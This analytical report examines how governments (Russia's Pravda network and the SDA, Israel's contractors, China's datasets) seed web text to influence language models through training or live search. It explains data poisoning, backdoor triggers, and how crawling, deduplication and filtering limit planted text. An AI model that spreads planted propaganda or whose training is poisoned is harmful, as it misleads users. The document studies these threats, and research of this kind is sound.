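# How states seed the web with text to shape future language models

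## How web text reaches a language model

Seeding means publishing text on the web so that language models will learn from it or retrieve it. A language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. It learns to do this from an enormous body of writing, most of it copied from public web pages. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models with extra training in answering questions. Anyone who can put up a web page can therefore, in principle, affect what a future chatbot tells its users, and governments that already spend money on propaganda have an obvious reason to try. The most widely discussed case is the Pravda network, a group of automated pro-Kremlin websites that republish Russian state media and Telegram posts in many languages.

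A web page can influence a chatbot's answer by two routes. The model may have learned from the page during training, months or years earlier, or the chatbot may have fetched the page when the user asked. The routes differ in speed, in the evidence they leave and in how hard their effects are to undo, but public discussion often conflates them.

### From a website to a training corpus

In an invented example, a government contractor runs an English-language news site that publishes a 600-word article claiming that engineers are hiding a crack in a neighbouring country's new dam.

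First, a crawler, an automated program that downloads web pages in bulk, has to fetch the article. The most important public collection of crawled pages comes from Common Crawl, a nonprofit founded in 2007, whose archive holds over 300 billion pages. According to Common Crawl's *November 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026), the latest release covers two weeks of crawling and contains 2.20 billion pages from 41.2 million hosts (a host is roughly one website). About 768 million of the page addresses were new to the archive, so a new article on an obscure site may get in, but is not certain to.

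*Measuring What the Crawler Sees* (Paris et al., 2026) traces most of the well-known open training corpora, including C4, The Pile, Dolma and FineWeb, to this one archive, as well as the web portions of GPT's and Llama's training data. The paper also points out that no later filter can recover a page the crawler never fetched.

The crawler stores the page's code, including menus, cookie notices and links to other stories. Extraction software removes these and keeps the running text. For the dam story, that leaves the headline and 600 words, or about 800 tokens. A token is the unit of text a model processes, about three quarters of an English word.

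Developers then discard most of what they have. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) document this stage in unusual detail in *Olmo 3*, because the Allen Institute for AI released the model of that name together with all its training data. They started from 104 Common Crawl releases and first applied simple rules: a blocklist of spam and adult sites, limits on length, checks for too many symbols or too much repetition, and a language detector that kept only English. The dam story is ordinary English prose, so these rules probably wouldn't remove it unless its site is on the blocklist.

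Deduplication comes next. Suppose forty sister sites carried the same story under different mastheads. One pass compares a digital fingerprint of each document and removes exact copies. Another finds documents that differ only in details such as headers and footers, and keeps the most recently crawled version. These two passes would leave one copy of the forty, or close to it. A third pass cuts long passages that recur across the corpus, leaving at least one occurrence of each. The rules and deduplication together reduced Olmo 3's web collection from 252.6 billion documents to 9.7 billion, though many of the removed documents were repeat crawls of the same page. A propagandist who relies on copying therefore adds much less text to the training data than the number of copies suggests, at least when the developer is this thorough.

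After that, a quality classifier scores each remaining document. A classifier is a small model that sorts text into categories, and Ettinger and colleagues trained this one to tell helpful explanations and chat answers from ordinary web pages. They divided the documents into 24 topics and 20 quality tiers, then drew more heavily on the higher tiers. The score measures how closely a document resembles those explanations and answers. The classifier cannot check facts, so a false article in clear prose can score as well as a true one.

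The finished Olmo 3 corpus came to 5.93 trillion tokens, 76% of them from web pages. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) describes a model trained on more text, 20.7 trillion tokens, including Common Crawl text up to October 2025. That text went through much the same sequence of steps, plus a classifier for sensitive content. A single copy of the dam story would make up about one part in seven billion of the Olmo 3 corpus.

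### From the corpus to an answer

The first and largest stage of training is pretraining, in which the model goes through the corpus and predicts each token from the ones before it. After each batch of a few million tokens, the training software adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the correct predictions slightly more likely. Pretraining took about 47 days for the larger Olmo 3 model, counting two shorter stages on specially selected text.

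Training on the article changes the model's weights very slightly, and this change is mixed in with the changes from everything else the corpus contains about the dam, the country and its engineers. The model does not store the article as a file that someone could look up and delete. One hostile story has very little effect if news agencies and engineering journals have covered the dam at length, but it may be a large part of what the model learns about the dam if reliable sources have barely covered it (researchers call such a topic a data void).

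Pretraining produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives and is poor at conversation. Post-training turns it into an assistant. Developers first train the model to imitate example conversations, then train it on pairs of better and worse answers, and then reward it for good results on further tasks, many of which a program can check. These stages teach style and skills far more than facts about particular dams. When someone asks the assistant whether the dam is safe, it answers fluently from its weights, usually without indicating which pages shaped the answer.

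Web text takes time to reach a released model. Olmo 3's web text stops at 31 December 2024 and the model came out in late 2025, so its web text doesn't include a story published in January 2025. Anyone seeding text to influence training has to publish it long before any effect could appear.

### The second route: live search

Most chatbots can also search the web while they answer. The software sends a query to a search index, fetches some of the resulting pages and adds their text to the model's input alongside the user's question. The model then writes an answer based on this input, often with links, and its weights don't change. The dam story could reach a user this way the day it is published, and a careful user could click the link to see what kind of site it came from.

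Data voids matter for live search too, perhaps more, because a search for a topic that only hostile sites cover will return those sites. *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), a brief from the Global Disinformation Index, identifies this as live search's weakest point and suggests an exclusion list of sites with known ties to malicious state actors as a possible remedy.

OpenAI and Anthropic partly separate the crawling they do for training from the crawling they do for search. OpenAI runs one crawler, GPTBot, for training data and another, OAI-SearchBot, for search, and a site owner can allow one and block the other. If a site allows both, OpenAI may use a single crawl for both purposes. Anthropic also uses separate crawlers for model development, web search and fetching pages at a user's request.

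The difference matters most when someone wants to remove the text. A site owner can change the instructions that tell crawlers which pages they may visit, and OpenAI says such a change takes about 24 hours to reach its search results. A developer that wants to keep a propaganda site out of its answers should be able to act about as fast by having the search step skip that domain. But once text has shaped a model's weights, the only fix is to retrain the whole model at great expense, according to *Pravda in the pipeline*, an April 2026 audit of Common Crawl by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab).

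Later training can remove much of the effect of planted text, even when nobody designs it to do so. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) pretrained small models on text that included planted passages favouring one company over a rival, such as Airbus over Boeing or the reverse. They then gave the models ordinary post-training without planted text. A model with 65 million weights kept about 40% of the bias, and one with 709 million kept less than 15%. Commercial models are hundreds or thousands of times larger, so these results may not apply to them. What a model has learned from planted text stays in its weights until further training changes them, and blocking the domain that published the text does not remove it.

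### Data poisoning and its two outcomes

Security researchers use the term "data poisoning" for adding or altering training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. Seeding fits this definition when it targets training, but not when it targets live search, because then no training data changes.

A successful attack can have either of two results. One is a default shift, a change in what the model says to ordinary questions. After a default shift about the dam, anyone who asked about it in their own words would be somewhat more likely to read that it is unsafe. Graf and colleagues measured this kind of bias by checking whether the model gave a higher probability to sentences favouring the planted company than to the same sentences with the names swapped.

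The other result is a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as an odd phrase. Without the trigger the model seems normal, so a backdoor is hard to find by asking it questions.

The number of documents needed to install a backdoor is a poor guide to the number needed to shift a model's default answers. Souly and colleagues, in a 2025 experiment that both DFRLab and Graf and colleagues cite, needed only about 250 documents to install a backdoor, regardless of the model's size. DFRLab presents this as evidence that a handful of documents can compromise a model's answers in general. But a rare trigger phrase has almost no competition in the corpus, whereas a claim about a well-known war or election has to outweigh everything else people have written on the subject. A propagandist would normally want to shift the default answers, since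 members of the public do not type secret phrases.

### Seeding, absorption and "LLM grooming"

Models also pick up propaganda written for human readers. States have long published slanted news, and crawlers collect it along with everything else. In a case documented by DFRLab, the Russian state outlet RT ran an article in January 2023 promoting the false story of American biological weapons laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl archived it at least 17 times that year. When the researchers gave the article's opening sentence to the base version of Llama 3.1 405B, a large Meta model, it completed the article almost word for word. RT has a large human audience, and nothing about the article suggests that RT wrote it with training data in mind. The same test recovered nothing from a site belonging to Doppelgänger, another Russian operation. Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 of that site's pages,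 so presence in the crawl does not guarantee that a model will reproduce a text.

A text has the same effect on a model's weights whether or not its author meant to influence the model, so the author's intent may make no difference to the user. But intent matters a great deal to what researchers can conclude from the evidence. They cannot infer a seeding campaign just because a chatbot repeats a Kremlin claim, nor can they infer from the size of a campaign that it has changed any model.

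The phrase "LLM grooming" was meant to name the deliberate seeding of the web with text to influence large language models (LLMs). It comes from *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops*, published on 26 February 2025 by the American Sunlight Project, a Washington group that studies disinformation. EU DisinfoLab names Sophia Freuden as the report's primary author. The report examined the Pravda network, which the American Sunlight Project estimated was publishing at least 3 million articles a year on sites that people rarely visited and could barely use. Freuden and her colleagues concluded that the most likely intended readers were machines. They allowed that the network might also have other motives, such as saturating the web so that people would repeatedly see the same claims and come to believe them.

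The report distinguished grooming from propaganda that models take in inadvertently and from data poisoning, which it treated as a type of cyberattack. It called grooming "a much more covert form of infiltrating training datasets". Under the broader definition of data poisoning given above, grooming for training is one form of it. According to a footnote, outsiders did not know whether developers remove duplicated text of the kind the network produces. The developers of Olmo 3 and JoyAI-LLM Flash do remove duplicates, which weakens the assumption that more copies mean more influence. The practices of the largest commercial labs are harder to inspect.

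The phrase soon spread beyond its first meaning. In March 2025 the company NewsGuard published an audit of chatbots that repeated the network's claims. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) presented the audit as building on the February report, although it is impossible to tell from a chatbot's answer alone whether a claim came from training or from search. By November 2026, Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies were applying the term to live search in *LLM grooming, measured* (2026). They examined the sources cited in 18,263 answers from four AI search assistants around that year's Latvian election. The Pravda network accounted for 1% of the citations to hostile-state sources, and most of the rest went to overt Russian state media and institutions. The researchers attributed the differences they found between languages mainly to how the assistants retrieve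 pages, and less to coordinated interference.

To change what a model has learned, a state needs a crawler to fetch its text, the filters to pass it, and later training to leave its effect in place. Neither the size of a propaganda network nor a bad answer from a chatbot is enough to show whether a state can do this. If it can, the amount of text required matters a great deal, because almost anyone could produce a few hundred documents but not a few hundred million. The change may also be hard to notice, since the developer holds the corpus but cannot read it all, and outside researchers can usually see only the model's answers.

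## Which states have tried it, and what shows their intent

A state's intent is easier to show than its effect on a model, because contracts, plans and propagandists' boasts sometimes become public. Israel has paid American firms, under public contracts, to influence chatbots through websites. Leaked files indicate that a Russian agency working for the Kremlin planned something similar. China's government openly supplies training data to developers in other countries. The Pravda network is the most famous case, but no contract or plan for it is publicly known, so researchers have had to infer its purpose from what its sites do.

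Of these kinds of evidence, a contract that lists influence on chatbots as a service is the strongest, because it commits someone to attempting it. A genuine internal plan is nearly as good, though agencies plan more than they carry out. A public statement may be a boast or a sales pitch. Behaviour is the weakest evidence, because the owner of a site that looks made for machines may have had search engines in mind or may have built it badly.

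### The Pravda network

VIGINUM, the French government's service for detecting foreign interference online, published the first description of the network in *Portal Kombat* (February 2024). Its analysts started from one French-language site and traced 193 related ones through shared servers, icons and page code. The oldest, from 2013, carried local news for Russian and Ukrainian towns, much of it about sport and festivals. After the invasion of Ukraine, the operators added 41 sites for Ukrainian cities. In June 2023 they launched five "pravda" sites aimed at France, Poland, Spain, the German-speaking countries, and Britain and the United States.

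The sites published nothing original. The software copied text from state media, Telegram posts and official local websites, and machine-translated it where necessary. The translation was so careless that one article called the French foreign minister, Catherine Colonna, "The Column". The five sites published 152,464 articles between 23 June and 19 September 2023, or about 1,700 a day.

Few people read the sites. VIGINUM reported an average of about 31,000 visits per site in November 2023, based on estimates by the traffic-measurement company Similarweb. At the summer's publication rate, that is about three visits per new article.

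The network kept growing after the French report exposed it. Within weeks, fact-checkers working with the European Digital Media Observatory documented a significant expansion inside the EU (*Russian disinformation network Pravda grew bigger in the EU*, 2024). By June 2024 the network had grown from five domains to 59 domains and subdomains. By February 2025 the American Sunlight Project counted 182, but many redirected to one another, leaving 97 distinct sites. New sites targeted Africa, Asia and the Middle East, along with NATO, individual languages and heads of state such as Emmanuel Macron. The operators launched a site for Syria shortly after the Assad government fell in December 2024.

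The best-known figure for the network's output, 3.6 million articles a year, often circulates as a count for 2024. It is actually an extrapolation from a small sample. The American Sunlight Project picked ten of the 97 sites at random and counted what each published in a 48-hour period in January or February 2025. The total was 2,134 articles, an average of 213.4 per site. The researchers scaled this up to 20,273 articles per 48 hours for the whole network, and from there to a year. (Multiplying 213.4 by 97 gives about 20,700; the published figure matches 95 sites.)

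Ten sites are a weak basis for estimating a total when their output varies so much. The Serbian-language site alone published 1,112 of the 2,134 articles, while the one for Guinea-Bissau published three. The sample also missed some of the busiest sites. The one aimed at the United States published 3,474 articles in 48 hours, more than all ten sampled sites together, so the researchers thought their estimate was probably too low. The network certainly published thousands of articles a day, but its exact yearly total is uncertain, and no comparable count for late 2026 appears to be public. The network was still active enough in 2026 for AI search assistants to cite it around the Latvian election.

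The American Pravda site received 955 visits in December 2024, lasting 29 seconds on average. At the rate measured a month later, the operators were publishing more than fifty articles for each of those visits. The median Telegram channel attached to a Pravda site had eight subscribers.

The American Sunlight Project argues that the sites were meant for machines. Its researchers found that the pages had no search function and sometimes would not scroll, and that the operators made no visible effort to win an audience. RT, by contrast, has clear layouts and branded programmes. Many sites for non-English-speaking countries had also gained an English version, and the English pages for North Korea and Syria were sometimes identical, which made them of little use to Syrian readers.

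The project also pointed to the timing: the operators registered the first "pravda" domains in February 2023, three months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. This argument is weaker, because the same network had been running aggregator sites since 2013 and began building the ones for Ukrainian cities in April 2022, before ChatGPT existed. The war is at least as good an explanation for the move into Western languages.

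Search ranking is another possible motive. VIGINUM found that all the active sites appeared to benefit from search engine optimisation, which means designing pages to rank higher in search results. The French site did not appear for broad searches such as "France Ukraine", but it could reach the top of Google for narrow searches tied to the day's news. In October 2023 it came first for "leader palestine syndicate". The American Sunlight Project counts this optimisation as evidence of LLM grooming because it shows an interest in automated readers. But people optimised pages to reach human readers long before chatbots existed. It is also hard to separate the aim of reaching people from that of reaching chatbots, since a page that ranks first for an obscure query is also well placed to appear in a chatbot's live search.

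The operators may also have been trying to impress whoever pays them with large numbers. A network that "covers" 97 targets looks good in a progress report even if nobody visits its sites. Several details fit this explanation, such as the Basque site that carried no news about the Basque Country. The leaked files described below show that Russian influence contractors do report figures to their clients. But this explanation is a guess, because no public document shows who pays for the Pravda network or what they ask for.

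Automation could explain much of the rest. Once someone has written software that copies, translates and posts articles, adding another subdomain takes almost no extra work, so the network's size is poor evidence of a deliberate plan. Neglect would also explain the broken scrolling and overlapping pictures. The American Sunlight Project itself concluded that one set of addresses, for Hungary, Japan and Romania, was probably a mistake made while adding languages.

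Some of the behaviour suggests that the operators also wanted human readers. They opened accounts on Telegram, VK, X and Bluesky, which would be odd if they were writing only for crawlers. In December 2023 a Wikipedia editor cited two articles from the French site in a day-old entry on the Red Sea. VIGINUM did not show that the editor worked for the network, but a citation like this puts the network's material in front of people who would never visit the site. It also places the material in a source that model developers value.

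It is reasonable to think the operators want machines to read their pages, if we count search engines as machines. The narrower claim that they set out to change what language models learn in training depends on the operators' neglect of human readers and a suggestive date. It may well be true, but the other explanations fit the evidence almost as well.

### Dougan's remark and the leaked Russian plans

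The most quoted statement of Russian intent came from John Mark Dougan, a former American police officer who lives in Russia. In January 2025, he told a roundtable in Moscow that pushing Russian narratives could change "worldwide AI", according to NewsGuard's March 2025 audit of chatbots.

In November 2026 hackers published data from the computers of Dougan, a participant in Russian propaganda. The data included chats, emails and a reconstruction of his own program for spreading disinformation articles in bulk with the help of AI. Bernhard (2026) reported on the material in *Dein Kampf ist an der Informationsfront* ("Your fight is on the information front") for the German newsroom Correctiv, which checked samples of it. Dougan belongs to a team at the Center for Geopolitical Expertise in Moscow and has worked for it since 2021. The centre is responsible for Storm-1516, a campaign of fake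 news sites and manipulated videos that has targeted elections in Germany and also been active in France and the United States. American and European authorities have linked the centre to the GRU, Russian military intelligence.

When Dougan talked about changing AI, he was part of Storm-1516, a state-linked operation, and had the software to publish at scale. But Storm-1516 is separate from the Pravda network, so his remark doesn't show why the Pravda sites exist. He was also speaking in the city where his sponsors work, and had good reason to make his methods sound powerful.

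Better evidence of Russian intent emerged in May 2026, when hackers released files from the Social Design Agency (SDA), a Moscow firm that the US, the UK and the EU have sanctioned for supporting Kremlin-directed disinformation. In *Russia's Wiki Warfare Tries to Distort Reality, Documents Show*, Baker and Bengani (2026) examined 73 of the files for Bloomberg, dating from May 2023 to April 2026. Under the heading "Project 2026", the agency's staff proposed a network of news outlets, fake think tanks and reference sites copied from Wikipedia to influence search results and AI chatbots.

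A planning document for Germany, dated 15 January, lists 200,000 web pages as already created. It set monthly targets of editing 100 articles for search engines and using edited articles to "train" six AI platforms. The Armenian plan was for a "self-replenishing knowledge base", a copy of Wikipedia in which editors would insert hostile material about politicians into the most-read pages. According to JAMnews' *Leak reveals secret documents on Russia's hybrid attacks against Armenia*, one goal was to make systems such as ChatGPT answer questions about political figures in line with Kremlin interests. JAMnews gives the planned scale as more than 50,000 clone websites, but Media.am's *Leaked SDA Files Show Hybrid Operations Against Armenia* (2026) gives it as more than 50,000 edited pages, which is much more plausible.

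Media.am thought the material was probably authentic but cautioned that hackers could have mixed forged files with real ones. Most of the files don't carry the agency's logo. European officials and researchers told Baker and Bengani that they believed the files were genuine, partly because the proposals resembled SDA documents that the US Justice Department had disclosed in 2024. The reporters also used historical internet records to confirm that 42 websites visible in screenshots of the agency's publishing system had existed. Almost all of them shared a single Russian address that also appears in the files.

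Part of the Armenian plan seems to have been carried out. Baker and Bengani found three sites, registered in January 2026, with pages about Armenia copied from Russian-language Wikipedia. The proposal called for hosting in Turkey to hide the Russian origin, and a Delaware company with an office in Turkey hosted one of the sites. The provider suspended all three on 9 June, two days after the Armenian election. The German document did not name its sites, so people outside the agency can't easily check the figure of 200,000 pages.

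The files also connect the work to the Russian state. In the chats, Sofia Zakharova, an official in the Kremlin's information and communication directorate, discussed funding and approvals. In July 2024 she wrote that they were still waiting for a go-ahead from "SVK", probably Sergei Kiriyenko, the Kremlin's first deputy chief of staff.

If the files are genuine, they are the strongest evidence that people working for the Russian government have tried to influence language models, though the method is much less clear. A monthly target of six "trained" platforms makes little sense for pretraining, because web text reaches a model slowly that way. The planners may have meant getting edited pages into live search results or feeding articles to chatbots in conversation, or they may not have known how these methods differ from pretraining.

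Human audiences still mattered a great deal to the agency, which measured its successes in views. It credited a false story about Volodymyr Zelenskyy buying apartments in Dubai with 86 million views, of which 10 million came from 19 of its own "project contractors". Such reporting makes padding a plausible motive in Russian operations generally.

### Israel's contracts

The evidence about Israel is different because Israel hired Americans. The US Foreign Agents Registration Act requires people who do certain political or publicity work for foreign governments to register with the Justice Department and file their contracts and the material they distribute.

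Clock Tower X, a firm led by Donald Trump's former campaign manager Brad Parscale, registered on 18 September 2025. Its first contract was worth $6 million and ran to 31 December, according to Sludge's *Israel's New U.S. Influence Campaigns Target TikTok, Churches and ChatGPT* (2025). The money came through Havas, an international advertising group. Most of the contract was for ordinary publicity. Responsible Statecraft, an online magazine, found that at least 80% of the content had to suit young audiences on platforms such as TikTok and YouTube, with a minimum goal of 50 million impressions a month. But the firm also agreed to deploy "websites and content to deliver GPT framing results on GPT conversations".

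GPT stands for "generative pre-trained transformer", the type of model behind ChatGPT. The contract's wording is clumsy but leaves little doubt that the client was paying for an attempt to change how chatbots frame their answers. The contract does not appear to distinguish between training and live search, but its December end date suggests that live search mattered more at first, since training would have taken too long. Washington Examiner's *Israel funds front websites* reported that the contract also required monthly search engine optimisation campaigns. Pages that stay online can still enter later training corpora, whether or not anyone planned it.

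Drop Site News' *Israel Is Paying Millions to Train AI Chatbots*, a July 2026 investigation, reports that the contract grew to $46.5 million, nearly eight times the original sum. By then the firm had published hundreds of blog posts. One asserted that most journalists in Gaza were linked to terrorist organisations. Another cast doubt on accounts of the Israeli military's killing of Hind Rajab, a five-year-old Palestinian girl. Most of the sites had only a few hundred unique visitors a month.

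Official filings confirm the relationship and show that it continued. In a filing dated 7 June 2026, Clock Tower X (2026) declared a formal written contract with Havas Media Network as its foreign principal. The U.S. Department of Justice index lists further material filed on 30 July and 2 August for the "State of Israel via Havas Media Germany GmbH". On 31 July, three more people registered as working for Clock Tower X.

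Parscale's team told Axios that it was "seeing success" in getting popular AI systems to use information from its sites, but declined to provide data. This confirms the intent but is weak evidence of the effect, since a contractor will naturally describe its work as successful. Drop Site analysed chatbot answers and training data, and the disinformation experts who reviewed the analysis thought the campaign was working. The reliability of that judgement depends on whether the test could distinguish what the chatbots learned in training from what they found through search.

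The Washington Examiner found that all of the sites, which look independent at first glance, carry a statement that Clock Tower X runs them "on behalf of the State of Israel". In February 2026, Clock Tower X filed an article from a site called Allyvia with the Justice Department. The article carries the same words and argues that a US-owned nuclear facility in Israel would fit Trump's foreign policy.

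Like the Pravda network's sites, Clock Tower X's sites have almost no readers, and we know from the contract that chatbots were among the intended audiences. Low traffic is therefore consistent with seeding, but it does not prove it, because most failed websites also have low traffic.

A second Israeli project, the Hanover Institute for Public Policy, drew attention in the summer of 2026. It presented itself as a think tank and published 124 reports totalling more than 560,000 words in nine days, by The Guardian's count. According to Gizmodo's *Israel Seeds Internet With Articles From Opaque Group to Influence AI Chatbots*, which drew on the Guardian's reporting, the institute does not exist as a legal entity, has no physical address and names no authors. The advertising agency Piro supplied the content as a subcontractor of Havas. On its website, the institute defended the anonymity by saying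 that a finding should be judged by its sources and that the subject attracts harassment. The site's "About" page does disclose the institute's affiliations.

The evidence of intent is slightly weaker than for Clock Tower X. Piro stated in a filing that the aim was to educate the American public, and the passages journalists have quoted from it do not mention chatbots. But the site includes a file called llms.txt, which is meant to make a site's content easier for language models to read. Piro also advertises a service called "AI Story Optimization" for companies that want chatbots to present their products favourably. And few people would read 14 reports a day averaging 4,500 words each. Together, this evidence makes it very likely that the site is meant for machines, though this is still an inference.

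Israel's campaigns are the best documented because American law forces contractors to disclose them. That law doesn't require disclosure when a government runs a campaign from its own offices or through firms outside the United States, so the public record can't show which states seed the most text.

### China's supply of training data

China's government has taken a more direct approach by offering developers the data itself. Pierson and Wang described the policy in *China wants to shape what the World's AI knows* (The New York Times, August 2026). Earlier that year, the country's National Data Administration published a plan to build "high quality" datasets in more than two dozen strategic fields by the end of 2028 and share them worldwide. At an AI conference in Shanghai in July, China promised data to dozens of developing countries that want to build their own systems.

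Some of these datasets already exist. The largest, WanJuan ("ten thousand scrolls"), comes from the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and covers subjects such as history, law, medicine, literature and current events. Its makers designed it to match "mainstream Chinese values". It is available in Chinese, Arabic, Korean, Russian, Thai and Vietnamese. Chinese institutions have put datasets of this kind on GitHub and Hugging Face, where developers worldwide look for code and data.

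A training dataset has no use other than training models, so there is no need to infer that models are the target. It is uncertain how much of the policy is about political influence. The plan's fields include scientific research, industrial manufacturing and autonomous vehicles, where propaganda is of little use. Chinese developers are themselves short of good data, and Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group told the Times that removing domestic barriers to data was Beijing's top priority.

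China also has ordinary reasons to want more Chinese text in training corpora. In 2023 researchers at the Beijing Institute of Technology found that ChatGPT described the basketball player Yao Ming as a woman and confused two classic Chinese novels. A better supply of Chinese data would help with such errors. But accuracy was not the researchers' only concern. They also complained of "biased commentary about China" and noted that ChatGPT did not refuse political questions. Kenton Thibaut, who studies China's role in global technology at the Atlantic Council, argues that the larger goal is to make the world safer for the Communist Party.

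Supplying a dataset differs from putting up websites because the developer receives all the data directly, without waiting for a crawler, and knows its name and origin. The developer can therefore decline it, or use the medical text and leave out the current affairs. The risk is greatest for developers with few alternatives, such as a small team working in a language with little text online. Pierson and Wang do not report that any particular foreign model has changed its political answers because of WanJuan.

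A study in *Nature* found signs that China's ordinary state media have influenced American models, but newspapers such as the People's Daily publish for human readers, as RT does. The dataset policy is deliberate, but it is too recent to explain those effects.

### What a page costs

The best available figure for the price of a page comes from the Hanover Institute. The Jerusalem Post found a $100,000 work order dated 20 July 2026 in Piro's filings, for a "Fact-Based Content Initiative" on behalf of Israel's Foreign Ministry. It covered strategy, research, editing, production and distribution planning. If the order paid only for the institute's 124 reports, each cost about $800, or 18 cents a word. The true figure is probably lower, because the order covered other services and the institute may have kept publishing. The technology site 404 Media believed that AI had written most of the text.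 If so, producing another report would cost almost nothing.

The same calculation is useless for Clock Tower X because most of the $46.5 million presumably went on video, advertising and influencers. Dividing the whole sum by several hundred blog posts gives something like $100,000 a post.

On the Russian side, JAMnews found monthly budgets in the SDA files for front "research" institutes. The agency budgeted 1.5 million roubles to run one in Israel and twice that, 3 million, to distribute its content and pay influencers. It budgeted 5 million for another in Egypt. The reporting doesn't include how much either institute published, so the cost per page can't be calculated.

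Copied text costs far less. The Pravda network's operators pay for servers, domain names and some maintenance, and spread the cost over thousands of articles a day. Money is therefore unlikely to limit a state that wants to publish a lot of text. Even half a million words of original reports cost less than many television advertisements. Yet the Hanover Institute's nine-day output comes to about 750,000 tokens, or one part in eight million of the Olmo 3 corpus.

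### Covert seeding, advocacy and commercial optimisation

Governments have long argued their case abroad, and companies have long tried to rank well in searches. Marketers now sell "generative engine optimisation", the writing and arranging of web pages so that chatbots will use them. Piro uses the same methods in its work for Israel that it offers to sellers of consumer products. The American Sunlight Project recognised this overlap and held that "malign intent" sets LLM grooming apart.

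Concealment is easier to check than intent, because a government will usually consider its own message true and its purpose legitimate. The SDA planned to disguise the origin of its Armenian encyclopedia by hosting it in Turkey, and its files include plans for phony think tanks. One such site, the "World Center for Strategic Studies", summarised a paper presented at a French research institute and added a conclusion about European crisis that was not in the original. By contrast, Ruwiki, an encyclopedia that also began as a copy of Wikipedia, is open about being Russian, though its content may be just as false. It describes the 2022 Bucha massacre as a "provocation".

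Clock Tower X's work counts as disclosed because its sites name their sponsor. The Hanover Institute is harder to classify because it discloses its affiliations on one page but uses the name and format of an independent institute on the others.

Disclosure protects people who visit a web page much better than people who use a chatbot. A sponsorship notice at the bottom of a page may well be lost when the text is extracted. Even if it survives, the model may repeat a claim from the article without it. Brandon Stewart, a Princeton sociologist who co-wrote the *Nature* study, told the Times that AI "disconnects the messenger from the message". A government can comply fully with a labelling law and still reach chatbot users who never see the label.

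## How crawlers find and store the pages

Governments can produce text cheaply, but a page affects training only if a crawler fetches it, and crawlers skip most of the web. Outsiders cannot see what the AI companies' own crawlers collect. Common Crawl's archive is open to anyone, so most of what researchers know about this step comes from it.

### How Common Crawl chooses pages

Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, works from a database of page addresses. It finds new addresses in links on public pages and in sitemaps, the lists site owners publish of their own pages. Sebastian Nagel, replying for Common Crawl to questions from Stegrell (2023, *Mixture of questions*), said that each domain's rank determines how many of its addresses the crawler samples. According to the Mozilla Foundation report *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* (Baack, 2024), people play almost no part in these choices,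 and the result is not a representative sample of the web.

The rank comes from a measure called harmonic centrality. Common Crawl first maps which domains link to which. To score a domain, the software finds the fewest links it takes to reach it from every other domain, then adds up the reciprocals of those numbers. A domain one link away contributes 1, a domain two links away contributes 1/2, and a domain with no path to it contributes nothing.

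Suppose 97 propaganda sites all link to one another and no other site links to them. Each scores 96. A local newspaper whose only link comes from a big portal scores about 50,000 if 100,000 other domains link to that portal. A network that links only to itself therefore stays near the bottom of the ranking. In *How SEOs Are Using Common Crawl's Web Graph Data for AI Ranking*, a post on Common Crawl's own blog, Burns (2026) writes that one link from a site near the web's core can outweigh dozens from isolated sites, and reports that marketers have begun to track these scores.

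To guard against floods of pages, the software also skips addresses with low scores and limits how many it takes from any one domain or host, according to *Questions about using Common Crawl for another Hugging Face project*, a forum thread. Once a site reaches its limit, publishing more pages adds nothing to the crawl. Adding subdomains, as the Pravda network's operators did, does not fully get around the limit, because it also applies to whole domains.

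Site owners can influence the crawler through robots.txt, a text file that names crawlers and lists the parts of the site they should not visit. Crawlers can ignore the file, but CCBot obeys it. Owners can also use the file to point crawlers to a sitemap. According to Common Crawl's *Frequently Asked Questions*, CCBot uses any sitemap it finds this way, though it normally archives only a random selection of a site's pages. A sitemap may be little help to a very low-ranking site, since in 2018 Common Crawl was taking new addresses from the sitemaps and news feeds of hosts in the 60 million highest-ranking domains.

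### The Pravda network in the archive

The English-language Pravda site lists a sitemap in its robots.txt file, and DFRLab considers this part of the reason so many of the site's pages are in the archive. But many ordinary sites do the same to help search engines, so the sitemap doesn't show that the operators had training data in mind.

Common Crawl's whole archive held 37 pages from that site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. DFRLab thinks the domain had probably become more valuable to the crawler, which would fit a rise in rank. But the operators were adding pages faster than Common Crawl archived them, so the number of unarchived pages kept growing.

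Common Crawl collects about two billion pages a month, so 40,000 pages are about one in every 600,000 it collects in a year. DFRLab predicts that these pages will "almost certainly" skew future models' answers on subjects that matter to Russian foreign policy. A count of unfiltered pages cannot support that much confidence, because the war in Ukraine is among the most heavily covered subjects on the web. DFRLab also suggests that the effect will be clearer in languages with less text, which is more plausible.

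Brandizzi's *The Digital Poisoners* gives a much larger count. He searched 29.1 billion Common Crawl documents for 306 domains that he associated with the network and found almost two million non-English documents from 2024 alone. But about a third were in Slovak and another third in Ukrainian. Slovakia has a long-established daily newspaper called Pravda, and Ukrainska Pravda is one of Ukraine's leading news sites, so his list of domains may well have included newspapers unrelated to the network. Brandizzi classed only 2.68% of the documents as hardcore propaganda.

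### Pages that arrive empty

CCBot saves the raw response that a web server sends, which for an ordinary page is HTML, the code that describes the page's content and layout. It does not run JavaScript, the programs that a browser runs after it loads the page. Many modern sites send nearly empty HTML and use JavaScript to fetch the article, so the archived copy lacks the article's text.

In 2024, Google's Threat Intelligence Group described Glassbridge, a group of Chinese public relations firms that distribute Chinese state media under other names. DFRLab found that Common Crawl had archived many of the firms' websites, but the archived pages that DFRLab spot-checked contained no article text. The firms probably chose a modern website template that loads articles with scripts, without thinking about crawlers that don't run them. A crawler that runs scripts, as Google's does for its search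 engine, could have read the articles.

### What a model could recite

DFRLab also looked for signs that a model had been trained on archived propaganda. It gave the base version of Llama 3.1 405B the openings of known articles to see whether the model would reproduce the rest. DFRLab chose a base model because the training that turns one into a chatbot tends to hide what it has memorised.

The audit's most striking result is that the model completed RT's "biolabs" article almost perfectly. DFRLab attributes this to Common Crawl copying the page 17 times in 2023. That may not fully explain the result, because Meta removes duplicates before training and could have kept only one copy. The model may also have seen the text on other sites that republished or quoted it.

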